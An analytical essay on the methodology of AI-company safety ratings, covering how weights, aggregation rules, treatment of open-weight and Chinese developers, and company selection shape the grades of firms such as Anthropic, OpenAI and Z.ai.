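Equal weights are as much a judgment as Stein-Perlman's, though they look more neutral. The ratio of two weights determines how much a company must improve in one area to make up for a decline in another. In FLI's index, existential safety and information sharing have equal weight. A company that abandoned its plans for controlling very advanced AI, and fell by a full letter grade in existential safety, could therefore restore its overall score by rising a full letter grade in information sharing. It might do this partly by publishing its system prompts, the standing instructions it gives its chatbot. I doubt many of FLI's reviewers would accept that trade if asked directly. Moving all of information sharing's weight to existential safety would lower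 Anthropic's overall score by about a third of a point.

### Why a weight can mislead

An area's effect on how companies compare depends on how much their scores in it differ, as well as on its weight. Readers naturally take a weight of 50% to mean that an area decides half the result, but it often doesn't. If a rater scores three companies on testing and planning, weighted equally, and all three score the same on testing, only their planning scores separate them.

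| Company | Testing | Planning | Total with equal weights | Total with 75% for planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 50 | 35 |
| B | 50 | 22 | 36 | 29 |
| C | 20 | 24 | 22 | 23 |

C scores highest on planning and A lowest, but A ranks first overall even when planning has three times the weight of testing. Planning would need about 94% of the weight to change the order.

AI Lab Watch's results show the same effect. The last column gives the largest difference each category makes between any two of the seven companies.

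| Category | Weight | Range of scores | Largest difference in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 0% to 44% | 11.9 points |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 2% to 8% | 1.3 points |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 0% to 68% | 9.5 points |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 0% to 12% | 1.4 points |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 0% to 5% | 0.6 points |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 0% to 35% | 2.8 points |
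| Planning | 6% | 0% to 26% | 1.6 points |

Scheming had the second-largest weight but made less difference than planning, which had the smallest. Stein-Perlman's weights hardly affected the outcome. With equal weights for all seven risk areas, Anthropic's total would have been 26% instead of 27%, Google DeepMind's 20% instead of 21% and OpenAI's 15% instead of 17%. The order would have stayed the same, except that xAI would have tied with Meta at 4%.

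An area's influence on the total score also depends on whether its scores rise and fall with those in other areas. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) gives the example of a university dean who weights research, teaching and administration equally. Scores in all three are equally spread out, but teaching and administration scores have a correlation of 0.7, while research scores are unrelated to either. The squared correlation between an area's scores and the total is 1 if the area predicts the total perfectly and 0 if it doesn't predict it at all. In this example it is 0.66 for teaching and for administration but only 0.23 for research, so a researcher could fairly complain that research counts for about a third as much as teaching.

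The same study examined six real indexes. In the 2009 Human Development Index, which the United Nations uses to compare countries, the weights ranged from 11% to 33%, but all four indicators had about the same influence. The indicators were so closely correlated that the weights were "little more than cosmetic". In an index of societies' sustainability, two areas had the same weight but unequal influence. Holding one of them constant would have removed 67% of the variation in the total, while holding the other constant would have removed only 9%.

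FLI's 2026 grades allow a rough version of this check. The table uses the number FLI assigns to each letter, since it doesn't publish exact domain scores. The "share of the spread" is an older measure that psychologists call an effective weight:

$$e_d = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(w_d s_d,\, S)}{\operatorname{var}(S)}$$

It divides the variation in the overall score $S$ among the domains, and the shares add up to 1.

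| Domain | Weight | Share of the spread | Squared correlation with the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | 16.7% | 19.8% | 0.94 |
| Risk assessment | 16.7% | 18.9% | 0.89 |
| Information sharing | 16.7% | 18.5% | 0.98 |
| Safety frameworks | 16.7% | 17.5% | 0.92 |
| Current harms | 16.7% | 14.6% | 0.67 |
| Existential safety | 16.7% | 10.7% | 0.90 |

Existential safety accounts for the smallest share of the gaps between companies because every company's grade in it was low. Its correlation with the total is still high, since the three companies that did best in it also did best in almost everything else. Paruolo and colleagues prefer the squared correlation, partly because effective weights can be negative. Both measures are useful for a safety rating, since effective weights show how much each domain contributes to the gaps and squared correlations show whether a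 domain adds information that the others don't. Current harms differs most from the other domains by squared correlation, so changing its weight is the most likely to change the ranking.

SaferAI weights its four areas equally, but they also contribute unequally to the spread in its total scores. By the same calculation, governance accounts for 32% of the spread, treatment for 31%, identification for 20% and analysis for 17%.

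One remedy is to rescale the scores so that every area has the same spread, but a company's score would then depend on how the others did. Adjusting the weights may not work either. Paruolo and colleagues found that, for most of the indexes they studied, matching real influence to the stated weights would have required giving some components negative weights, so a country or university would have lost points for doing better on them.

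A risk area with little influence on the ranking may still deserve its weight, because it can change the scores. Existential safety barely separates the companies, but it lowers their overall scores. Without it, Anthropic's score would rise from 2.66 to at least 2.85, a B-. A rater should keep the weight it believes in and publish the area's actual influence next to it.

### Strong in five areas, failing in one

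An ordinary average lets a developer's high scores in some risk areas offset low scores in others, which statisticians call compensation. In the previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's ratings, xAI got Fs for current harms and existential safety but still ranked fourth of eight developers.

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide that the organization wrote with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers three families of methods: adding scores, multiplying them, and methods that don't allow compensation. The geometric mean belongs to the second family. For six scores, it is the sixth root of their product:

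$$G = (s_1 \times s_2 \times s_3 \times s_4 \times s_5 \times s_6)^{1/6}$$

Suppose company A scores 80 in five areas and 5 in the sixth, while company B scores 60 in all six.

| Way of combining | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 67.5 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 50.4 | 60 |
| Lowest score | 5 | 60 |

A wins only with the arithmetic mean. The right result depends on what the sixth area is. If A publishes little about its models but is otherwise careful, 67.5 seems fair. If A can't stop thieves from copying a dangerous model, its good work on testing and safeguards may count for very little, because the thieves can remove the safeguards.

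The Human Development Index switched from an arithmetic to a geometric mean in 2010 so that a country could no longer fully make up for poor health with high income. Paruolo and colleagues found that the index's three areas would have had similar influence under either method, so the case for the change was mainly one of principle.

A practical drawback of the geometric mean is its extreme sensitivity to scores near zero, which are common and imprecise in safety ratings of AI companies. Hardly any rater can reliably tell a 1 from a 5, but if A's weak score fell from 5 to 1, its geometric mean would fall from 50.4 to 38.5. A score of 0 would make the whole result 0. Using the geometric mean would have little effect on FLI's leaders, because they have no scores near zero. With the letter values, Anthropic's mean would fall only from 2.55 to 2.45.

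Taking the lowest score is simpler, and makes sense when every area is essential. In FLI's 2026 results, though, no company got a lower letter in any domain than in existential safety. Grading by the lowest domain would turn the index into a rating of existential safety alone. Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+, Google DeepMind a D and everyone else an F. Some of FLI's reviewers might consider those grades accurate, but the index would no longer give companies a reason to improve in the other five domains.

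Some methods without compensation compare companies in pairs and count the areas in which each one wins. These comparisons ignore how large the differences are, which helps when the numbers are unreliable. But the results can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

It is probably best to mix these rules according to how the practices relate. Where either of two practices would be enough, a rater can take the higher score, as SaferAI does with outside verification. Where each practice is useful by itself, the rater can average the scores. Where a failure would make the rest pointless, the rater can set a cap, which readers can understand more easily than a sixth root. For example, a company that fails in security could get no more than a C.

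### FLI's ranking without current harms

People have most reason to dispute the weight given to the current harms domain. It covers injuries that have already happened, which is a reason to give it more weight. But much of its evidence comes from benchmarks, and one of FLI's reviewers called it "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". Someone who shares that doubt might leave the domain out and average the other five.

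FLI's published results are enough to estimate what would happen. Multiplying a company's overall score $S$ by six gives the sum of its domain scores. Subtracting its current harms score $h$ and dividing by five gives the new average:

$$S' = \frac{6S - h}{5}$$

Readers see $h$ only as a letter grade. FLI appears to round down, so a C- would cover scores from 1.7 up to 2.0 and an F scores from 0 up to 0.7. Grades in the previous edition fit this reading, with a D- for Alibaba Cloud's 0.98 and a D for DeepSeek's 1.02.

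| Company | Overall score | Sum of six domains | Current harms | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 5.28 | C- (1.7 to 2.0) | 0.66 to 0.72 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 5.22 | C- (1.7 to 2.0) | 0.64 to 0.70 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 3.90 | F (0 to 0.7) | 0.64 to 0.78 |

When the overall score includes all six domains, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and xAI rank fifth, sixth and seventh, and xAI is more than 0.2 points behind the other two. When it leaves out the current harms domain, the three companies' score ranges overlap, so nobody outside FLI can tell which company is ahead.

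xAI would certainly come fifth if its current harms score was below 0.32, as it would be if most reviewers gave it an F and the rest a D-. If its score was just under 0.7, it would probably stay seventh. The fewer points xAI got for current harms, the more it would gain from dropping the domain.

The first four places would not change. Meta's average would be at least 1.38, far above any of these three. FLI lists xAI's fall from fourth to seventh among its main findings, and xAI would have lost fourth place to Meta even if current harms were left out of the score. The size of the fall, one place or three, depends on a weight that FLI chose and a domain score it didn't publish.

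### What should count most

One option is to weight risk areas by severity, on the grounds that a disaster that kills millions is worse than any harm chatbots have done so far. A rater could take the weights from a survey such as MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, which shows how severe experts expect different AI risks to be on a scale from 1 to 5. But this scale is too compressed to use directly, because the highest possible rating is only five times the lowest, while one risk could easily be thousands of times deadlier than another.

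Others would put likelihood first, because people are suffering from some harms now, while the worst disasters may never happen. A natural compromise is to multiply likelihood by severity. Suppose one kind of harm is certain to kill 100 people a year and another has a 1% chance each year of killing a million. The expected deaths per year are 100 and 10,000, so the second would get 99% of the weight. If the chance of the second were one in 100,000 instead, its expected deaths would be 10 and it would get 9%. Reasonable people disagree about the risk from advanced AI by at least that much, so this method moves the argument from the weights to the probabilities without settling it.

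A third view is that a rating should emphasize what the company controls. A developer can decide whether to test a model before release, but it can't by itself solve a scientific problem that the whole field has failed to solve. Suppose that, in the first version of the example, good practice could prevent 80% of the certain deaths but only 5% of the expected deaths from the disaster. It would then prevent 80 certain deaths and an expected 500 deaths from the disaster, so the disaster's weight would fall from 99% to 86%. One objection is that the company also controls whether it builds the dangerous model at all.

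Finally, a rater might give more weight to areas with better evidence. Stein-Perlman weighted his criteria partly by their importance for safety and partly by how much signal they provided. This keeps guesswork from dominating the total, but it favors whatever is easy to measure. Readers also can't tell whether a low weight means that an area is unimportant or that the rater knows little about it.

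The most defensible way to weight a risk area is by how much harm a company could prevent by doing well in it, which depends on how severe and likely the harm is and how much control the company has over it. The quality of the evidence should be shown separately, for example as a range around the score.

Nobody can calculate such weights precisely, so a rater has to ask people. For its own indexes, the OECD gets advice on weights from expert groups and then runs statistical checks. One method in the handbook is budget allocation, in which each expert divides a fixed number of points, often 100, among the areas. FLI's seven reviewers could do this in a few minutes. They should do it before they see the evidence, so that nobody can adjust the weights to help or hurt a particular company. FLI should also publish how much the reviewers disagreed.

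Another method, "benefit of the doubt", gives each company the weights that suit it best. Without limits on the weights, this would be far too generous, since every company would be graded only on its best domain. But the method is useful for checking whether a low grade is due to the choice of weights. Mistral's best grade in any domain was a D-, so no change to FLI's weights could have raised its overall grade above that.

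### A profile without a total

A rater can avoid choosing weights by publishing a profile of separate grades instead of a combined score. The method in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* would produce such a profile. A profile also suits readers with different needs. A hospital buying a chatbot may care most about current harms and privacy, while a government official may care more about dangerous capabilities.

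Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. In FLI's 2026 results, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a higher letter than any of the other six companies in every domain, so they would take the top three places under any set of weights. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is almost as secure. OpenAI did better only in risk assessment, where both companies got a C+, so the gap was less than 0.4 points. If the other five domains were weighted equally, risk assessment would need more than 57% of the total weight for OpenAI to come first.

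The main argument for publishing a total is that readers will work one out anyway. A journalist with six letter grades per company will probably count the A's and F's or average the grades, which weights the areas equally but is less precise than a published total. Without a total, companies could also advertise their best grade and ignore the rest.

Letter grades alone can also give the wrong order. Alibaba Cloud matched Z.ai's letter in five of FLI's domains and beat it in governance, with a D- to Z.ai's F. Z.ai still has the higher overall score, because each letter covers a range of scores.

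Raters should therefore show the profile first, with a number for each area, and put the total and its weights below it. With almost no extra effort, they could also provide a spreadsheet in which readers can enter their own weights. If a small change in the weights would reverse the order of two companies, as with Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, the rater should list them as tied.

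## One rubric for unlike developers

If someone uses OpenAI's models to plan a cyberattack, OpenAI can notice and close the account. Z.ai can do that on its own service, but it can't see what people do with downloaded copies of its GLM models. A criterion on monitoring users therefore doesn't measure quite the same thing at both companies. Similar problems arise when a rater compares a Chinese company with an American one, or a startup with Google.

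Psychologists who design tests call the missing property measurement invariance. A test has it if equally able people can expect the same score, whichever group they belong to. An arithmetic test in English lacks it if some of the pupils can't read English, because they will score lower than equally good pupils who can. In symbols:

$$E[X \mid \theta, g] = E[X \mid \theta]$$

Here $X$ is the score, $\theta$ is the quality the test should measure, and $g$ is the group. For a safety rating, $\theta$ is how carefully a company manages risk, and $g$ could be its country, its size or the way it releases models. The usual statistical checks need far more than nine or twelve companies, but a rater can still ask, for each criterion, whether two equally careful companies would get the same score.

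The comparison with pupils is limited because pupils don't choose their first language, whereas Z.ai chose to publish its weights. If that choice was careless, a lower score for Z.ai correctly reflects it.

### Criteria after the weights are public

Some common criteria apply to open-weight models as well as to closed ones, while others stop making sense on release day.

| Criterion | Once the weights are public | Reason |
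|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities before release | Still applies | The company controls the model until it publishes the weights |
| Removing dangerous material from the training data | Still applies | The model never learns the material, so users have no safeguard to switch off |
| Protecting whistleblowers | Still applies | It concerns the company's staff |
| Monitoring users and closing accounts | Can't apply to downloaded copies | The model runs on other people's computers |
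| Repairing or withdrawing a model | Can't apply to downloaded copies | Nobody can recall them |
| Protecting weights from theft | Changes its meaning | It matters only until release, and for models the company keeps private |
| Protecting safeguards from fine-tuning (further training) | Changes its meaning | A closed company can screen the training its customers request, but an open-weight company needs safeguards that survive any training |

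Testing before release matters more for an open-weight model, because the company can't fix the model after releasing it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) makes this argument and describes the main methods: automated tests, attacks by experts, and uplift trials, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model. FLI found that none of the nine companies it assessed had run an uplift trial on its flagship model. If a model released without this trial turns out to be more useful to attackers than expected, a closed company can still add safeguards, but an open-weight company can only improve its next model.

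A company that plans to publish a model's weights but may still cancel the release has to keep them secure until it decides. In August 2026, Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). The delay would have been useless if someone had stolen the weights during those two weeks.

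### Zero, left out or replaced

A rater has to decide what to do with criteria that an open-weight company can't meet. Suppose a rater uses ten equally weighted criteria, three of which require control over the model after release. Company O publishes its weights and averages 60% on the other seven. Company C keeps its model closed and averages 60% on the same seven and 40% on the remaining three.

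| Treatment of the three criteria for O | Company O | Company C |
|---|---|---|
| Score them zero | 42% | 54% |
| Leave them out | 60% | 54% |
| Replace them with a grade for the release decision, here 10% | 45% | 54% |
| Replace them with a grade for the release decision, here 80% | 66% | 54% |

Leaving the criteria out has the perverse result that a company can gain points by giving up control of its model. C could raise its score from 54% to 60% by publishing its weights, because its three weakest results would no longer count.

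Scoring them zero avoids this, but it treats every open release alike. O would get 42% whether it published a small model that can barely write code or one that can break into a hospital's network. Nobody needs to monitor the small model's users for cyberattacks, so the zero would measure openness rather than safety.

A better rubric would replace the three criteria with the question they were meant to answer, which is whether the company has shown that the remaining risk is acceptable. A closed company can point to its monitoring and its ability to withdraw the model, while an open-weight company has to show that the model is safe enough without them. Stelling and colleagues put this kind of evidence in a category called assurance processes, which includes safety cases, or structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. A safety case can rest on the model's inability to do serious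 harm, which an open-weight company can test by removing the safeguards, training the model further on dangerous tasks and seeing how much help it gives.

If the model turns out to be dangerous, the company can't honestly make that argument and deserves a score near zero. This standard demands more proof from open-weight companies than from closed ones, because a closed company that misjudges its model can correct the mistake.

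*Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends a similar approach to release, basing the level of openness on a rigorous risk assessment rather than ideology or commercial pressure. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already makes a distinction of this kind. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that sign it have to document each model they distribute in the EU, but free, open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

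### The test of GLM-5.2

SaferAI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 shows why the release decision deserves its own grade. Z.ai published the model's weights on June 16, 2026, thirteen days after FLI stopped collecting evidence. SaferAI tested the model on offensive cyber tasks and on dual-use biology, which could help with either medicine or weapons. It compared the model's performance and refusals with those of two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

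GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the closed models in ability and refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which cites TechCrunch's report on the evaluation. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it.

Those refusals also complicate the comparison, because a model that keeps refusing tasks gets a cyber benchmark score that mostly reflects caution rather than skill. SaferAI's estimate of how far GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.7 on cyber tasks must therefore depend on partial results or other evidence.

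Government testers reached similar conclusions about the model's ability. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model's overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber abilities to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found it similar to Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks. The gap may be somewhat larger for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

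The evidence on safeguards is less uniform. CAISI called GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security "mixed", which sounds milder than SaferAI's result. Both findings can be right, since SaferAI's result concerns refusals on two kinds of task and CAISI's is broader.

A rater could reasonably give refusals less weight for open-weight models, but shouldn't ignore them. A skilled attacker can train the refusals out of a downloaded copy, so they protect the public less than Claude's do. They would still stop people who lack the skill or patience to remove them, as well as people who use Z.ai's own service. Training a model to refuse obviously harmful requests is also a well-known technique, so a complete absence of refusals suggests neglect.

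### Do scorecards punish openness?

Supporters of open models object that ratings like these count the risks of openness but ignore its safety benefits. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos replied that this was overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. The Next Web reported both views.

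Both points seem right to some extent, and the balance probably depends on the model. A rater can grade a company's care without settling the matter, but it has to credit the safety benefits of openness where its criteria cover them. FLI's indicator for supporting outside safety research includes access to models, and publishing the weights gives researchers a lot of access.

Openness mostly doesn't explain the low grades of open-weight developers in FLI's index, which makes the objection less serious. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai all publish the weights of major models, and all got an F for risk assessment. But an open-weight company can do everything that domain covers, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and bringing in outsiders before release.

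The indicators that do disadvantage open models make little difference. Two of the nine current harms indicators are about protecting safeguards from fine-tuning and watermarking a model's output, which users of an open-weight model can often get around. Suppose reviewers weighted the nine equally and gave Z.ai zero on both. Leaving them out would multiply its score for the domain by 9/7. Z.ai got a C- there, which probably means a score below 2.0, so its composite would rise by at most:

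$$\frac{1}{6} \times 2.0 \times \left(\frac{9}{7} - 1\right) \approx 0.10$$

That would raise Z.ai from 0.88 to no more than 0.98, which is still a D- under FLI's apparent rounding rule. The same change wouldn't raise the overall letter grade of any of the other three.

Raters could introduce a newer source of unfairness by giving points for taking part in the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models. The Next Web reports that the framework doesn't cover open-source models so far, so an open-weight company couldn't earn those points even if it were willing to take part. The government can still test such a model, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but that assessment finished three weeks after Z.ai published the weights.

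### Legal duties and voluntary pledges

Three of the four open-weight developers in FLI's index are Chinese, which raises a separate problem. American and European raters are used to companies that publish voluntary policies, but a Chinese company may instead follow a legal requirement and report to a regulator, which leaves outsiders little to read.

FLI tries to correct for this with the summary of Chinese rules in its grading sheets. The summary covers binding national laws, local regulations, voluntary technical standards, drafts and policy guidance. FLI says it wants reviewers to interpret evidence in the regulatory setting it comes from instead of applying American and European assumptions. One of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, founded an AI safety institute in Beijing, but FLI doesn't say which domains he graded.

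Raters should treat binding laws, voluntary standards and draft rules differently. A rater can learn from a binding law what a company must do, but little about what it would do by choice. Following a voluntary standard reveals more about a company's own priorities, though officials may expect companies to follow it. A draft rule is not yet binding, so a company should get credit only if it acts on the draft early.

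Unlike obeying a law, signing a voluntary pledge shows some willingness, at least at the time, but the company can usually drop the pledge later. Pledges are also easier for some companies to make than for others. Five of FLI's ten information sharing indicators concern voluntary cooperation, including whether a company has reported to a process set up by the G7. China isn't a G7 member, so a Chinese company's absence from that process is weak evidence that it has something to hide. With equal weights within the domain, these five indicators make up 1/12 of the composite score.

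Silence can mean different things under different laws. Suppose that 30% of companies run a certain safety test where no law requires it, and half of those publish the results. Suppose also that 80% run it where a law does require it, but only 10% of those publish, because the results go to a regulator. The chances that a silent company has run the test are then:

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.5}{0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7} \approx 18\% \qquad \frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2} \approx 78\%$$

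These numbers are invented, and the second depends heavily on enforcement. If only 30% of companies obeyed the law, the chance would fall from 78% to 28%.

It also depends on whether the law covers the risk in question. Graham Webster of Stanford notes that Chinese rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic cyber or biological misuse (The Next Web). A rater could therefore assume that a Chinese model has been through some checks on political content, but would have little basis for assuming that anyone tested whether it would help with weapons. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks, which fits Webster's description.

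The case for crediting companies for practices the law requires is that a safety test protects the public equally whether or not it was legally required. A company also has less reason to publish a promise to do what it already must. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and raters still give OpenAI credit for having one, so they can't fairly deny a Chinese company credit for a practice just because its government requires it.

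The argument against giving developers credit for national regulation is that the rater may end up grading the government. Every company in the country would get the same credit, including those that break the law. FLI suggests that something like this happened, saying that the rating for each of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". It also reports that reviewers called it "complete passivity" to defer entirely to government guidance as a strategy for very advanced AI.

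The scores don't fully support that explanation. DeepSeek operates under the same national laws as Z.ai but scored 0.47 to Z.ai's 0.88. Even if DeepSeek owed its whole score to Chinese law and reviewers credited the law equally for both, the law wouldn't explain the other 0.41 points of Z.ai's score. FLI mentions Z.ai's greater openness and its arrangements for responding to incidents. FLI could find out how much the law mattered by asking reviewers for a second grade that ignores legal duties.

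The fairest rule is to give a company credit for what it can be shown to do, whatever its reason. The rater would treat a legal duty as evidence that the practice exists, and give it more weight if regulators enforce the duty and publish their findings. A company could then earn full credit by publishing the test report it already sends to its regulator, perhaps with sensitive details removed. Anything it does beyond the law would earn credit in the same way, so companies would still have a reason to do more than the minimum.

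### Smaller developers

SaferAI's list of twelve companies includes four that receive less attention than OpenAI or Google: Cohere, Naver, Magic and G42. They are small in different senses. Cohere is a Canadian company that sells AI to businesses, and Magic is a startup that builds coding models. Naver runs South Korea's biggest search engine, and G42 is a technology group in Abu Dhabi with wealthy backers.

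Cohere's 8% and Naver's 10% are the two lowest scores in SaferAI's ratings, but METR's survey of the twelve frameworks suggests that a company doesn't have to be among the biggest to have a thorough safety framework. The table uses the survey's findings on five elements, with Amazon and Nvidia for comparison. "Elicitation" means trying to draw out a model's full abilities during tests, so that the company doesn't underestimate them.

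| Company | When to halt deployment | When to halt development | Elicitation | How often to test | Who is accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Naver | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Magic | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists G42 as covering all five elements, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Nvidia, one of the most valuable companies in the world, covers only two, fewer than Magic, so size doesn't explain the difference. However, the survey records only whether an element is present, and Naver's 10% score from SaferAI shows that a framework can mention a subject without saying much about it.

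SaferAI helped write G42's framework. This may have produced a better policy, in which case other small companies could benefit from similar advice. But SaferAI also wrote the scoring criteria and knew what would earn points, so a high score from it would be weaker evidence of a good policy for G42 than for the other companies. SaferAI could ask outsiders to score G42's framework.

Some criteria depend on company size. Stelling and colleagues reward companies for having an executive risk officer and involving internal auditors. A bank with thousands of employees can separate the people who take risks from those who check them. In a startup with thirty employees, one person may have to do several jobs and an internal audit department would make little sense, so a zero on these criteria partly reflects headcount.

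Raters could reduce their demands on small companies, but they have to decide what "small" refers to.

Brundage and colleagues estimate that even a limited outside audit of one system costs $300,000 or more, which is a minor expense for OpenAI but a significant one for a startup. That is a good reason to let small developers meet the same standard in cheaper ways, such as hiring an outside risk adviser instead of a full-time officer. It doesn't justify lowering the standard, because the harm a model does to someone is the same whatever the size of the team that built it.

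Z.ai has far less money than OpenAI, but its GLM-5.2 was only months behind OpenAI's best models, so requirements based on revenue would be too lenient for Z.ai. Scaling requirements by capability makes them strictest for the models that could do the most damage, which is sensible for weapons and cyberattack risks. Someone has to test a model to find out how capable it is, so every company should have to run some basic tests. A company whose model gets a dangerous result would then have to meet the rest of the criteria.

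A company's reach, meaning the number of people who use its models, is a reasonable basis for deciding how much it should monitor for everyday harms. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to one user in a million, 1,000 people receive it if the company has a billion users, and one person does if it has a million. Reach is a bad basis for judging catastrophic risks, since an attacker needs only one copy of a model. For open-weight models, nobody knows the reach, because one download can serve one person or a whole country.

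A rater could combine these by basing the demands for catastrophic risks on capability and the demands for everyday harms on reach. Staff size would affect only how a company may meet those demands. FLI takes the simpler approach of using the same grading scales regardless of size or geography. That keeps the grades comparable as measures of protection, but a startup's low grade doesn't prove that its managers care less.

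### Who gets into the table

The choice of companies affects comparisons before anyone assigns a score. FLI and SaferAI select companies by such different rules that only five appear in both ratings.

| In both | FLI only | SaferAI only |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia |

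FLI focuses on companies that have the most capable models, or once had them and are still investing heavily. For the 2026 edition, it used the Arena leaderboard as of April 11, which ranks models by people's preferences between their answers. FLI also requires at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, and Mistral qualified under that rule. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten, but FLI kept it for one more edition because of its continued investment in advanced research.

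SaferAI rates only published frameworks. This rule excludes all four companies that only FLI rates. All four publish open weights, so a reader who relied on SaferAI's ratings would learn little about the developers whose releases are hardest to reverse. The rule also brings in companies with less capable models, such as Cohere and Naver, and their low scores pull down the median.

FLI's exceptions have a similar effect on its results. The average composite score of its nine companies is 1.27, which corresponds to a D. Applying the capability rule more strictly would exclude Mistral and DeepSeek and raise the average to 1.52, a D+.

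The regional rule matters more for FLI's conclusions. FLI contrasts Europe's leadership in regulation with Mistral's last place, and cites failing companies in America, China and Europe as evidence that poor safety is a global problem. But Mistral is only one company, and FLI added it because of where it is based, so its weak result doesn't show that Europe's frontier developers are careless or that European regulation has failed. Poor safety may still be a global problem, since no company in the index scored above a C+.

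A rule based on how far a company trails the leaders would be easier to defend. A rater could include every developer whose best model is less than a year behind the most capable ones, whether or not the company has published a framework. By Barry's estimate, Z.ai would easily qualify on cyber abilities. Tests of dangerous capabilities, such as CAISI's, would be a better way to measure the gap than Arena's rankings, because people can prefer a model's answers for reasons unrelated to the damage it could do. The rater could list companies added for regional balance in a separate part of the table, with grades but no rank.

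## How far the choices move a company's standing

Raters disagree about whether Meta or Google DeepMind manages risk better. Stelling and colleagues put Meta ahead by 21% to 20%, but they note that AI Lab Watch had Google DeepMind ahead by 20% to 5%. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also put Google DeepMind ahead in July 2026, by 2.01 to 1.32 on a scale that goes up to 4.3. A reader needs to know which of the raters' choices caused the difference before deciding whom to believe.

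### Scope, measurement and weight

Finance researchers have studied a similar problem in the ratings investors use to judge companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. The agencies that sell these ratings often disagree about the same company. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six agencies and split their disagreements into differences in scope, measurement and weight.

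The agencies differ in scope when they rate different things. In an example from MIT Sloan, one agency considers corporate lobbying and another doesn't. They differ in measurement when they score the same thing differently, perhaps because one judges labor practices by staff turnover and the other by lawsuits. They differ in weight when they disagree about importance, for example whether human rights should count for more than lobbying.

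To separate the three, the researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories. They could then see which categories each agency covered and how it scored a company in each. They estimated each agency's weights by finding those that best reproduced its overall ratings.

For one company and two raters, A and B, a simplified version of the split is:

$$S_A - S_B = \underbrace{\sum_{\text{A only}} w_A s_A - \sum_{\text{B only}} w_B s_B}_{\text{scope}} + \underbrace{\sum_{\text{both}} \bar{w}\,(s_A - s_B)}_{\text{measurement}} + \underbrace{\sum_{\text{both}} \bar{s}\,(w_A - w_B)}_{\text{weight}}$$

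Here $s$ is a score in one category, $w$ is the category's weight, and a bar marks the average of the two raters' values. Suppose A gives a company 80 for testing and 40 for planning, weighted equally, for a total of 60. B gives it 60 for testing, with 60% of the weight, and 20 for lobbying, with 40%, for a total of 44. The difference of 16 points splits into:

| Source | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
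| Scope | 0.5 × 40 − 0.4 × 20 | +12 |
| Measurement | 0.55 × (80 − 60) | +11 |
| Weight | 70 × (0.5 − 0.6) | −7 |

The parts can partly cancel each other, as they do here, so two raters may agree on a total while disagreeing about almost everything that goes into it. Scope and weight also aren't completely separate, because adding a category takes weight away from the others.

Berg and colleagues found that, on average, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement between ESG agencies, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. The split varied widely between pairs of agencies. Scope accounted for 81% of the disagreement between KLD and MSCI, but only 20% between KLD and S&P Global. The researchers also detected a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall view of a company influenced the scores it gave in particular categories. This resembles the halo effect that could influence FLI's reviewers.

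Nobody can make an equally firm estimate for AI developers. The ESG agencies rated hundreds of the same companies, while FLI and SaferAI have only five in common. FLI publishes no scores for individual indicators, and its reviewers choose their own weights. A researcher would have to infer how the panel weighted the four indicators in the safety frameworks domain from five letter grades, without knowing the indicator scores. There are also only a few ratings, and some are based partly on evidence from others. A researcher can still check whether a given cause is large enough to explain a particular disagreement.

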